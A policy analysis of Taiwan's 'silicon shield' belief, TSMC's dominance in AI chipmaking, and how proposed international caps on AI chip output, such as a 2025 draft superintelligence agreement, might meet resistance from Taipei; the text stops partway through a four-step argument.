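# Taiwan's silicon shield and its resistance to limits on chip output

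## Advanced chips, Taiwan's position and what an output cap would limit

The silicon shield is the claim that Taiwan's role in chipmaking deters China from attacking the island and gives other states, above all the United States, a reason to defend it. Commentators have used the phrase since about 2000, and many people in Taiwan see the idea as a matter of survival. Factories on the island make most of the world's advanced computer chips, including the great majority of the processors that train and run large AI models. Some people who worry about the pace of AI development want governments to agree on an output cap, which would limit the number of AI chips, or the total computing power of new chips, that the world may produce in a given period. A cap would mostly restrict production in Taiwan. If the Taiwanese believe that their chip factories keep them safe, their government might refuse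 a cap mainly for security reasons, rather than because of its views on AI or the lost income.

### From an American design to a data centre

A chip is a small piece of silicon whose circuits contain up to billions of transistors, which are microscopic switches. Logic chips do calculations and memory chips hold data. A chip factory is called a fab. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process with a number of nanometres. A smaller number means a newer process that packs transistors more tightly, though the number no longer matches any measurement on the chip. Leading-edge chips come from the newest processes in commercial use, which in late 2026 are 3 and 2 nanometres.

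AI chips are not always made with the most advanced process. According to *Chip manufacturing*, an article by the German technology site heise on results for late 2025, Nvidia was still using an improved 5-nanometre process for its AI processors. The main users of the 3-nanometre lines were probably firms such as Apple and Qualcomm, which design chips for phones and computers. A limit on AI chips would therefore apply to different products than a limit on leading-edge chips.

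Until the late 1980s, most companies that designed chips also made them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) started in 1987 as a contract chipmaker, or foundry, which makes chips only for other firms and to their designs. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for hundreds of customers, many of which own no chip factories. *All-In on AI* (2026), a paper from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, calls the arrangement symbiotic because American companies invest in design and Taiwanese companies invest in manufacturing. A separate Stimson Center commentary argued that Nvidia and Qualcomm could spend so heavily on research because they avoided the tens of billions of dollars it costs to build chip factories.

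An AI chip usually begins in the United States, as a design file at a company such as Nvidia. TSMC turns the file into a set of masks, which work roughly like stencils, and uses them to print the circuit onto a silicon wafer one layer at a time. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. The printing takes months. The next step is packaging, which for an AI chip means mounting one or more processors beside stacks of fast memory, most of it South Korean, on a shared base so that data can move quickly between them. TSMC calls its method CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Advanced packaging brought in close to a tenth of the company's revenue by late 2025, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. The finished packages go to server makers, many of them also Taiwanese, and from there to data centres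 owned mainly by cloud companies.

Taiwan does not control all of this supply chain. Besides the Dutch machines, its chipmakers need helium, gallium and germanium. Gallium and germanium come almost entirely from Chinese companies. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium before the war in Iran halted Qatari production in 2026. Other governments could in principle limit Taiwanese output without Taipei's consent.

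TSMC has also begun to make chips abroad. Its first fab in Arizona has been in volume production since the end of 2024, and a second should start making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027. In January 2026 the company was still applying for permits to build its first advanced packaging plant there, so it could not yet finish an AI chip in Arizona on its own.

### Market shares and economic weight

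The Stimson Center estimates that fabs in Taiwan make about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Other estimates are lower, mostly because they measure different things. They put Taiwan's share at "over half" of advanced chips, 60 percent of all chips, or 65 percent of some narrower category.

The word "advanced" can mislead, because TSMC applies it to everything at 7 nanometres and below, and the 7-nanometre process dates from 2018. Narrower definitions leave fewer rivals, and only Samsung and Intel compete with TSMC at the newest generation. The claim that Taiwan makes 60 percent of all chips is harder to believe, because South Korean and American companies make most of the world's memory chips and Intel makes many of its own processors. Taiwanese companies held about 65 percent of contract manufacturing in the early 2020s, and the claim about all chips is probably a similar figure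 repeated without the qualifier "contract".

Taiwan's share also depends on whether a statistic counts chips made by TSMC or chips made in Taiwan. Wafers from Arizona add to TSMC's share but not to Taiwan's, and the gap will widen as the foreign fabs grow. By sales, American companies take more than half of the world's chip revenue, as the Stimson Center notes, because the price of an Nvidia processor counts as Nvidia's revenue wherever the chip was made.

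TSMC's revenue rose 35.9 percent in 2025, to $122 billion, according to *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and has grown faster since. After third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion in 2026, the company raised its full-year growth forecast to about 44 percent, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. That would bring 2026 revenue to around $176 billion. October revenue was the highest for any month in the company's history and almost 60 percent above a year earlier, according to 黃 (2026), in *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成*. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October that supply still fell well short of demand and that it was impossible to judge whether the gap would widen or narrow, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

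How much of this comes from AI is hard to determine. TSMC said that AI accelerators, its term for processors that train and run AI models, made up a "high-teens percent" of its revenue in 2025, which works out to between $20 billion and $24 billion. People often cite the larger share from "high-performance computing" instead, which was 58 percent in 2025 and had reached 68 percent by the third quarter of 2026. That figure overstates AI's share because it also includes processors for ordinary computers and servers.

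Counting only accelerators as AI chips probably understates the portion of TSMC's business that depends on AI. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei described rising demand for general-purpose processors in AI data centres, which he attributed to the spread of AI agents. That portion therefore lies somewhere between the two figures, and how much of TSMC's business a cap affected would depend on how its drafters defined an AI chip.

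AI accelerators account for a growing share of TSMC's business, though the exact share is uncertain. In January 2026, TSMC expected its revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, and its total revenue by about 25 percent a year. At those rates, AI revenue would grow nine- or tenfold over five years and total revenue threefold, so accelerators' share of revenue would roughly triple.

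The Stimson Center puts the chip industry at roughly 20 percent of Taiwan's gross domestic product. The industry's total output was about NT$6.5 trillion ($204 billion) in 2025, but that figure measures sales, which include the cost of bought-in materials, so dividing it by GDP would exaggerate the industry's contribution. More than 300 companies work in the industry, from design to testing. TSMC alone had a market value of around NT$59 trillion ($1.9 trillion) in November 2026.

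TSMC is also building at a pace it calls unprecedented. It plans 13 new fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad, and it has committed $265 billion in total to Arizona. The company says it takes more than five years to develop a new process and bring it to high-volume production. An output cap agreed by governments in 2027 would conflict with plans that TSMC and its customers had settled long before.

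### Taiwan's political status

Taiwan has had its own government since 1949, when the leaders of the Republic of China lost the Chinese civil war and retreated to the island. The People's Republic of China has never ruled Taiwan, but it claims the island as part of its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Only about a dozen states, most of them small, keep formal diplomatic relations with Taipei, and Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations.

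The United States switched its recognition to Beijing in 1979. Since then, American law has provided for the sale of defensive weapons to Taiwan, but no treaty obliges Washington to fight for it, and presidents have usually declined to say whether they would. This policy, called strategic ambiguity, is meant to keep Beijing worried that American forces would intervene, while leaving Taipei too unsure of American help to risk a war by declaring formal independence. Joe Biden departed from the policy more than once by saying that the United States would defend the island, but Donald Trump returned to it.

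Few governments treat Taiwan as a state, which makes its place in international agreements awkward, including those on chips. In January 2026 the United States formalised Pax Silica, a declaration on the supply chain for AI and semiconductors. Fourteen countries had signed by April, but Taiwan, which the Stimson Center calls "perhaps the most indispensable partner" of the United States in this field, had not. It had endorsed the principles in a joint statement with Washington, and American officials hinted that it might sign later. Negotiators of an output cap would have to find a similar way to include Taiwan, where most of the cuts would happen.

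### The two halves of the claim

The silicon shield claim has a half about China and a half about the United States, and either could be true without the other.

One half of the silicon shield argument is that attacking Taiwan would do China too much harm. Chinese manufacturers depend on Taiwanese chips, and China imported more than $100 billion worth of them in 2021. A war would interrupt that supply and damage the world trade that China's prosperity relies on. The Stimson Center takes a moderate version of this view, saying that the shield does not make Taiwan invincible but "substantially raises the risks" of military action.

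The half of the silicon shield argument about the United States is that if American technology companies cannot get their best chips anywhere else, Washington has a strong interest of its own in keeping Taiwan out of Chinese hands, whatever it thinks of the island's democracy or legal status. People who hold this view expect Washington to act on that interest through arms sales, warnings to Beijing and, as a last resort, military intervention. *All-In on AI* suggests that large joint investments in AI chips could tie American interests to Taiwan's even more closely.

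Taiwan's chip industry could deter China from attacking in two ways. China would risk losing chips it needs, and the United States might intervene to protect its own supply. New fabs in Arizona make the United States less dependent on Taiwan but don't directly change China's dependence. A ban on selling chips to China gives Beijing less to lose in a war, while the United States remains as dependent as before.

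### Four kinds of limit

No cap on AI chip output is in force, so evidence about how Taiwan's government would respond to one has to come from other kinds of limits, which only partly resemble a cap. To illustrate the differences with invented numbers, suppose the world makes 100 AI chips a year and 90 of them come from Taiwan.

Relocation changes where chips are made. The Trump administration wants domestic production to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. If Taiwan made 90 of every 100 advanced chips and production of 30 of them moved to Arizona, the world would still get 100, and Taiwan would make 60.

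A destination limit restricts who may buy chips, as when the United States bars the sale of certain AI chips to China. The fabs can keep making as many chips as before as long as buyers elsewhere want them, and at present those buyers want more than TSMC can supply.

Taiwan's N-2 rule is a technology limit on its own companies, whose plants abroad may use only technology two generations behind the newest at home. The rule does not limit how many chips they make. It keeps the newest production in Taiwan, so it works against moving chipmaking abroad.

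Of the four, only an output cap restricts how many chips are made. Suppose the world makes 100 AI chips and Taiwan makes 90 of them. If a cap of 70 is imposed and every producer cuts in proportion, Taiwan's output falls by 30 percent to 63, but its share of the world total is still 90 percent and foreign customers have no more alternatives than before. Such a cap would weaken the shield if Taiwan's protection comes from the volume of business a war would stop or from the wealth that chips bring in, but not if it comes from being hard to replace.

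The effects of a cap would depend heavily on how it was drafted. Negotiators could limit either the number of chips or their total computing power. If they limited computing power, each improvement in chip design would reduce the number of chips allowed. They would also have to divide the allowance among producers, and national quotas could end up moving production out of Taiwan. If the cap were 70 chips and the United States secured 30 of them for fabs in its own territory, Taiwan would make at most 40, and its share would fall from 90 percent to 57 percent.

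## Who in Taiwan believes that chips protect the island

The phrase "silicon shield" came from a foreign journalist, and Taiwanese politicians took it up much later. In *‘Silicon Shield’*, a podcast episode from the United States Institute of Peace, Jeremy Chiang, a researcher at a Taiwanese foundation, credits the phrase to Craig Addison, an Australian who had edited the trade magazine *Electronic Business Asia* in the mid-1990s.

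### Addison's argument and the industry in 2000

In September 2000, the United States was considering a missile defence system for East Asia. Addison (2000) argued in a newspaper article, *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, that Taiwan already had another kind of protection. IBM, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Cisco relied on Taiwanese firms such as Acer, Quanta and TSMC for manufacturing and parts. If a Chinese attack stopped those shipments, Addison expected technology companies in the United States, Japan and Europe to lose trillions of dollars in market value. He thought US military action to protect Taiwan was "highly probable" because so much American business depended on the island. Chinese officers might not see this, he wrote, but President Jiang Zemin, an engineer and former minister of electronics, must.

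In Addison's account, China holds back from attacking Taiwan because it fears the American response. Addison did not say that Chinese factories needed Taiwanese chips, either in the first article or in a longer version for the Taipei Times (2001). That argument became common later, as China's electronics industry grew.

Addison compared Taiwan's electronics with Kuwait's oil. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. The coalition said it was protecting Kuwait from a dictator, but Addison thought it mainly wanted to protect the oil supply, and he expected the United States to fight to protect the silicon supply too. The comparison supports the claim that the United States would defend Taiwan, but not the claim that chips would deter an attack. Kuwait's oil may have brought the rescue, but it did not prevent the invasion, because Saddam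 Hussein had concluded that Western countries would not interfere. Addison mentioned that miscalculation but did not ask whether Beijing might repeat it.

When China fired missiles into the Taiwan Strait in 1996, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. Addison read this partly as a warning not to disrupt Taiwanese exports, but he offered no evidence that either government had taken chips into account. By May 2001 he called American intervention "certain". President George W. Bush had said a month earlier that US forces would protect Taiwan, and Addison expected the heads of Dell and Cisco, who both supported Bush, to urge the president to intervene.

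Taiwan's industry was broad in 2000, but it did not yet dominate production of the newest chips. The island ranked third in the world in information technology hardware, counting the factories its companies ran in China, and fourth in semiconductors. Dell bought $4.5 billion of computer parts from Taiwan that year, along with almost all its notebook computers. More than 300 American chip designers without factories got over half their silicon wafers from Taiwanese foundries. Addison's shield therefore depended on how much trade a war would interrupt, and an output cap would weaken this version of the claim more directly than any other.

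His book, *Silicon Shield*, came out later in 2001, and a documentary followed in 2009 (Hsieh, *New Bloom*, 2019). According to the Taipei Times (2009), the film argued that the computer chip had guaranteed Taiwan's survival.

### Presidents and ministers

Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), president from 2016 to 2024, gave the phrase "silicon shield" official standing in an essay for the American magazine *Foreign Affairs* in autumn 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage. She wrote that the chip industry was a shield with which Taiwan could protect itself and others from authoritarian governments' attempts to disrupt supply chains. Her claim is vaguer than Addison's argument, since it does not say that chips would stop an invasion or bring in the American navy. It was also a small part of the essay. The Presidential Office's *President Tsai publishes article in Foreign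 Affairs on Taiwan's democracy* (2021) and Chin's newspaper report *Taiwan determined to defend itself* both presented democracy as the main theme.

Tsai's government also called the industry a "divine mountain that guards the nation". The Taiwanese had long used the expression for the Central Mountain Range, which weakens typhoons as they cross the island, and they now commonly use it for TSMC. The expression can mean that chips deter China, or only that they keep Taiwan rich.

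Other officials were uneasy with the idea. The economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, said in late 2021 that the industry seemed connected to national security as well as the economy. Her ministry then said in a statement quoted by the Taipei Times (2022) that it was "more appropriate" to speak of Taiwan's important position in the global supply chain than of a silicon shield. A year later Tsai made a similar point, saying that the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips was "not a risk", according to an end-of-year article in the Taipei Times (2022).

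Tsai's successor, Lai Ching-te, also of the DPP, has suggested that other powers have reasons to prevent a war over Taiwan. Some of Lai's officials use the word "shield" freely. In April 2025 the head of the National Development Council, the government's planning agency, told legislators that artificial intelligence was already a second shield after semiconductors. He hoped to build another from silicon photonics, which uses light to carry data, according to AI Taiwan's *Taiwan to focus on silicon photonics, build new economic shield*. He described the shields as guarding both the country and its economy, so it is hard to tell whether he had a Chinese attack in mind.

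Deputy Foreign Minister Francois Wu said in December 2025 that Taiwan would keep making the "most advanced" chips at home and remain "indispensable" to the industry, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

In July 2026 reporters asked the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, whether TSMC's expansion in the United States could weaken the shield. Kung dismissed the worry but did not reject the idea of a shield (Tseng, Lin and Chao, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). He said that TSMC had announced 16 fabs and advanced packaging plants in Taiwan, and that the United States would never have that many. Two weeks later, after TSMC promised to invest another $100 billion in the United States, the cabinet said it would work to keep the company's best technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026).

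An output cap would make Kung's answer harder to give. He reassured the public by counting factories, and a cap could leave some of them idle or unbuilt.

### Whether the shield is official doctrine

The silicon shield is looser than a doctrine in the usual sense, a principle that a government states formally and plans around. Tsai used the phrase in print, and within three months a ministry in her government was advising against it. The armed forces' declared strategy of resolute defence and multi-domain deterrence relies on military means to stop an invasion.

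Taiwanese law protects the chip industry, partly on security grounds. In 2025 the legislature revised the Industrial Innovation Act, which governs large investments abroad. According to heise online's *TSMC not allowed to produce chips with cutting-edge tech in the US*, the new Article 22 lets the authorities attach conditions to such investments, and the economy ministry cites national security as one reason. Yih (2026), in *The Case Against the Proposed Chip Security Act in Taiwan*, adds that the ministry can refuse an investment beforehand or, in serious cases, order a company to sell it afterwards. The government also keeps a list of core critical technologies to guard against leaks. The list includes processes of 14 nanometres and below, according to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki.

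These rules are consistent with the shield argument, but a government that only wanted to protect its companies' technological lead might write similar ones. Japan, South Korea and the European Union have also passed measures to protect critical technologies, as Yih notes, and none of them expects its factories to prevent an invasion. Yih describes the silicon shield as a term from Taiwan's political discourse.

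The government has also considered using chips to put pressure on other countries, which is different from relying on them for protection. Bloomberg Law's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025) reports that the foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said in November 2025 that chip export controls were among the diplomatic options under assessment. Taiwan had briefly threatened to impose them on South Africa.

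Keeping the newest chipmaking in Taiwan is official policy. The silicon shield is one of several reasons politicians give for that policy, so "doctrine" is too strong a word for it. A government that accepted an output cap would not break any formal commitment to the shield, but its opponents could quote years of its own speeches against it.

### How the two main parties use the idea

James Lee, a political scientist who helps run a yearly survey at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, describes two versions of the argument in *Dispatch from Taiwan* (Lee 2024). In the positive version, TSMC makes the United States more likely to defend Taiwan. In the negative version, the United States will not defend Taiwan if TSMC moves to the United States. The two are logically compatible, and the negative version makes little sense unless the positive one is at least partly true. But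 Lee found that DPP supporters were more willing to endorse the positive version, while supporters of the Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, leaned towards the negative one.

The difference fits the parties' views of the United States. The DPP keeps its distance from Beijing and relies heavily on American support, so it has reason to present chips as a bond with Washington. The KMT favours closer relations with China and is more sceptical of American promises. DW reported that the KMT has accused Lai of letting a foreign government weaken the shield.

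In February 2026 the KMT announced a bill on chips and national security. It would keep the most advanced research and production in Taiwan, limit the size of factories abroad and require the legislature's approval for exports of advanced chip technology (Wang and Shih, 2026, *KMT to propose legislative oversight for advanced chip technology exports*). The KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party together hold a legislative majority, but the KMT had not published the bill's text by early August. Yih argues that giving legislators a say over individual investments would violate the constitution.

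Kung opposed the bill, warning that such a law could drive advanced research overseas and "undermine the 'Silicon Shield'", according to a summary by Dan Nystedt that the account AI Gossip (2026) reposted. Both parties thus treat the shield as worth protecting but disagree about which of them is putting it at risk.

That rivalry would make a cap harder for either party to accept. The legislature approves treaties, so a DPP president who signed a cap as a treaty would need votes from an opposition that already accuses the DPP of giving the industry away. A KMT president would face the same accusation from the DPP.

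### What surveys have found

Good survey evidence is scarce. Two polls included direct questions about the shield, and their results differ widely. Academia Sinica commissioned telephone interviews in 2023 (Taipei Times, 2023), and the Foundation for the People, chaired by the KMT politician Johnny Chiang, ran an online poll in 2025 (Taipei Times, 2025). The table uses the newspaper's paraphrases, which may differ from the original questions.

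| Poll | Sample | Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia Sinica, 14–19 September 2023 | 1,211 adults, by telephone | The chip industry is a "silicon shield", and TSMC's importance could prompt the US to send forces | 44.6% | 47.9% |
| Foundation for the People, 18–21 February 2025 | 1,042 adults, through Facebook adverts | The chip industry is an "economic central mountain range" guarding Taiwan against Chinese military threats | 83.8% | 8.8% |
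| Foundation for the People, 18–21 February 2025 | The same 1,042 adults | The chip industry is a "silicon shield" that would prompt the US and other Western countries to intervene if China attacked | 62.5% | 30.8% |

The 2023 poll has the better method, and it shows an even split. With about 1,200 respondents, its three-point gap is too small to show which view was more common. Lee said soon after the survey that over 50 percent did not believe the argument, which would match the published figure if he left out people who gave no opinion. He also said most respondents rejected the negative version of the argument, that the United States will abandon Taiwan once TSMC has moved.

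Many people expected American help for reasons other than chips. In the same 2023 poll, 65.4 percent said they believed the US president's pledge to protect Taiwan. At least a fifth of the sample must therefore have believed the pledge without accepting the shield argument.

The 2025 figures do not establish that belief in the shield rose by 18 points. The foundation recruited people through Facebook adverts, and although it weighted the answers by age, sex, region and education, people who answer an advert for a political poll may differ from the rest of the population in other ways. The poll also took place while President Trump was threatening tariffs and accusing Taiwan of stealing the American chip industry, an accusation that 88.4 percent of respondents rejected. And the "central mountain range" is a patriotic image that people may endorse without thinking about deterrence. At least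 a fifth of respondents agreed that the industry guarded Taiwan but did not agree that it would bring foreign troops.

In the poll, 84.8 percent said that the economy ministry should not let TSMC transfer its 2-nanometre process, then its newest, to the United States even if Trump pressed harder. Far more people wanted to keep the technology than believed it would bring a rescue. Even voters who doubt the shield could therefore strongly oppose a government that gave up chipmaking.

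Later waves of the Academia Sinica survey included questions about TSMC's investments in the United States. Wen-Chin Wu, one of Lee's colleagues, found that respondents disagreed sharply over whether the investments strengthen or weaken Taiwan's security, according to *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security*, from Stanford's APARC. Some thought the factories tied Taiwan and the United States together, while others thought they gave away Taiwan's leverage.

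Neither poll in the table asked whether China would hold back because it needs Taiwanese chips, or how people would feel about making fewer chips while keeping the same share of the world market. The results are little evidence of whether the public thinks China's need for chips deters it, and only weak evidence of how the public would see a cap on output.

### Critics in Taiwan

Some of the scepticism comes from the chip industry. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told the *New York Times* in 2023 that semiconductors would not lead China to invade Taiwan, but also that China "will not not invade Taiwan because of semiconductors" (Taipei Times, 2023). He was rejecting both the fear that TSMC makes Taiwan a target and the belief that it protects the island. Liu had a commercial reason to keep his company out of discussions of war, but he was also disputing a belief that flatters it.

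*There is no such thing as a "silicon shield"*, an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (June 2025), called the idea a damaging myth. It argued that Taiwan would matter to the United States even with an economy the size of Guam's, and pointed out that Washington had supported the island when it was a dictatorship. It also objected that the idea makes Taiwan's friends appear to care more about chips than about 23 million people, and makes the Taiwanese seem to be holding the world hostage. American support began decades before TSMC existed, which is a good argument against the view that chips are the main reason for it. But chips could still be an additional reason, and perhaps a growing one.

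The belief could also make people complacent, since someone who is sure that the world will rescue TSMC has less reason to pay for weapons or accept longer military service. The available surveys give this worry only limited support. In an Academia Sinica poll that the Taipei Times (2026) reported in March, 58.7 percent said they would resist a Chinese invasion "at all costs" even if the United States sent no forces, and 56.5 percent said they would if it did send them. If expecting rescue made people less willing to fight, the second figure should have been clearly lower. Wu warns, though, that answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording, and that younger people are much less willing to fight.

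People can also say they would resist without giving anything up. Wu found that support for higher defence spending drops sharply when the question mentions higher taxes. According to Yih, the opposition majority that wants stricter controls on chip technology has substantially cut the government's proposed military spending. Faith in the shield might explain that combination, but so might rivalry between the parties and the KMT's belief that better relations with Beijing would lower the risk of war.

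## Proposed limits on AI chips and what they would take from Taiwan

No government appears to have proposed a cap on AI chip output. The detailed plans come from a small group of researchers who think AI could soon become too capable for people to control, and most of those plans would restrict what people do with AI chips rather than how many are made. Taiwan still matters to most of the plans because they rely on tracking chips from the factory onwards, and most of the factories are in Taiwan.

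### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest of these plans, with fifteen draft articles and a commentary. Its four authors, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. They use the term to mean AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think learning to build it safely could take decades, and they accept that governments do not yet have the will to sign such an agreement.

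The draft's main limit is on training, the long computation that turns data into a working model. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. To prevent secret training, governments would move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored data centres. People could keep using existing models.

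Article VI lets chip production continue under monitoring. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the fab through testing, packaging and assembly until it is installed in a declared data centre. They would also monitor the production of fast memory. If inspectors cannot track a fab's output, or have not yet begun to, the fab must stop making AI chips until the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff, declares the monitoring acceptable. In their notes, Scher and colleagues also consider a ban on all new AI chips, but only as a fallback if monitoring fails or smuggling continues, since a ban would give up the benefits of using the chips for permitted purposes.

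The article's last paragraph allows but does not require the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, to cap the total number of AI chips made each year. The cap is meant to keep any country from building up enough capacity to quit the agreement and race to superintelligence before others reacted. It should leave room to replace ageing chips and for "modest expansion" in approved uses. The paragraph gives no figure and no rule for dividing the total among producers, so Taiwan's share would depend on later bargaining.

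Even a mild cap that only froze output would keep production far below TSMC's plans. If the company's AI business would otherwise grow by 57 percent a year, in line with its revenue forecast, a freeze would leave production 36 percent below plan after one year and 59 percent below after two. These figures use revenue as a rough proxy for the number of chips. Even without a cap, the training limits would reduce demand, because companies would no longer need chips for the largest training runs.

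### What the draft would let Beijing do

The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would act only by consensus. Either member could veto decisions of the technical body. The United States could therefore block any output limit it disliked, but Taiwan would initially have no vote. Scher and colleagues expect that other states with particular leverage over AI might join the council later. Taiwan has more of that leverage than almost any other state, but China would presumably have to agree to its joining.

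Some seemingly technical powers in the draft would give China a say over factories in Taiwan. A fab without accepted monitoring stands idle until the technical body clears it, and China could veto the clearance. Sales of AI chipmaking equipment, even between members, need the council's consensus, so Beijing could block the Dutch lithography machines that TSMC needs for its planned fabs in Taiwan. It could also block machines for Arizona, which might slow relocation.

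The technical body would pass everything it collects, including inspection results, unfiltered to the American and Chinese governments. Inspectors on short-notice visits are supposed to report only what bears on the agreement, and a member can reject individual inspectors. Taiwan might still find it hard to accept that monitoring data from its most important factories would go to Beijing, since Taiwanese law treats the processes inside them as secrets.

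Leaving would be difficult because a state that withdraws must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Many countries own little such equipment, but if Taiwan withdrew, it would have to give up the factories that many of its people think protect them.

Article XII would probably worry Taiwan's defence ministry most. It lets members take "protective actions", including sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware, if they have credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The article forbids annexation and the use of such actions as a pretext for taking territory. The council would review each action, but since it decides by consensus, China could probably block a finding against itself. Beijing might gain a legal argument for striking a Taiwanese facility,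 though not a right to invade.

This analysis is based on a draft that negotiators would surely rewrite, and Washington would hold the same vetoes over Chinese factories. But a Taiwanese government would rely on American goodwill to keep its fabs running, and the silicon shield is attractive partly because it gives Washington a reason to help other than goodwill.

Scher and colleagues recognise that Taiwan "complicates our agreement concept". They propose copying an existing arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors to its nuclear sites. It could likewise declare itself bound by the AI agreement and open its fabs to inspection.

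Under the draft, only members could have the capacity to make AI chips, and they would normally refuse to sell chipmaking equipment to anyone else. The arrangement would therefore have to give Taiwan a member's rights as well as its duties, which would take more than a declaration. Another risk is that Beijing would claim its own signature already covered Taiwan.

The paper's notes on Taiwan cover legal form and inspections, but not what Taipei might ask for in return. More generally, the paper expects that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, and use sanctions where those fail. But the benefit Taiwan would ask for is security, which a council that includes China is badly placed to offer.

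### Other plans to limit production

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a cap more directly. Chipmakers would need licences to produce high-performance AI chips above set thresholds, and governments would divide a ceiling on world output into quotas for their own manufacturers. It lists Taiwan among the governments that might do this, along with the United States, the European Union, South Korea and Japan. A company that exceeded its quota could face fines, lose its licence or lose access to lithography tools and design software. Inspectors would compare a digital record of each batch of wafers with the factory's real output and shipments.

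Taiwan would help run the cap under this plan, so its consent is easier to imagine, but the list of examples does not include China. If Chinese producers stayed outside the quotas, they could expand while Taiwan limited its output, and China would need Taiwanese chips less each year. If China joined, it would again be unclear how Beijing and Taipei could sit in the same body.

The plan's historical comparisons are useful for considering what Taiwan might want in return for limiting its chip output. One is the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), whose members coordinate how much oil they produce. Another is the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, which used subsidies and penalties to get farmers to grow less. OPEC members can gain from higher prices, and the farmers received payments, but neither group thought its output was protecting it from invasion.

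*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists several ways to control fabs. Inspectors could check that a fab stays under a maximum number of chips or makes only authorised designs. Governments could also shut fabs down and confirm the closure by satellite or from electricity use. The paper rates closure as technically ready and inspections as still needing significant work. Closure would therefore be easier to verify, though it would also hurt Taiwan most.

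They also describe a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in making new AI computing power. They think it is feasible because chip production is expensive, large in scale and fragile, and say one state might impose it alone as a last resort. They describe the plan only briefly, without naming a country or explaining what acting alone would involve. It could mean withholding machines and materials, which would stop Taiwanese production without Taipei's consent. It could also mean using force against the fabs, most of which are in Taiwan.

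Production caps are still a minority idea even among researchers who want an international agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found caps in two, the plans by Scher and by Al Ramiah. Three included inspections of fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten favour tracking every new chip and halting any fab that inspectors cannot track. In the worst case, they write, governments could halt all new production, since only a handful of fabs, packaging plants and suppliers matter. They assess only technical feasibility, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, so they do not address whether Taiwan would agree.

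*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) had already warned that monitoring could be politically difficult because of the access it requires. The paper suggested that concentrating computing power in fewer countries would help, because fewer governments would have to cooperate. Concentration also gives each remaining government more power to refuse. A plan that depends on Taiwan's fabs therefore needs the cooperation of Taiwan's government, unless outsiders are willing to force it.

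*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries without certified rules for advanced AI could not import the best chips. This would take less from Taiwan than a cap on output, because it would restrict where chips could go but not how many Taiwan could make.

Political interest in slowing AI has grown in 2026 but has not extended to limiting chip output. In the summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). In September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI capabilities should improve more slowly to give safety work time to catch up. President Trump rejected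 a slowdown within days, saying that America must stay ahead of China, and Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit with China might be out of reach (Hsiao, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, 2026).

Beijing was hostile too. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If that is right, American negotiators would have to offer Beijing something, such as a larger production quota for Chinese fabs, which would make China less dependent on Taiwan, or better access to Taiwanese chips, which would make it more dependent.

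### From the shield to a refusal

The argument that belief in the silicon shield would lead Taipei to refuse a cap has four steps:

1. Under a cap, Taiwan makes fewer AI chips than it otherwise would.
2. Other countries then depend less on Taiwan.
3. With less dependence, China has less to lose by attacking, and the United States has less reason to defend the island.
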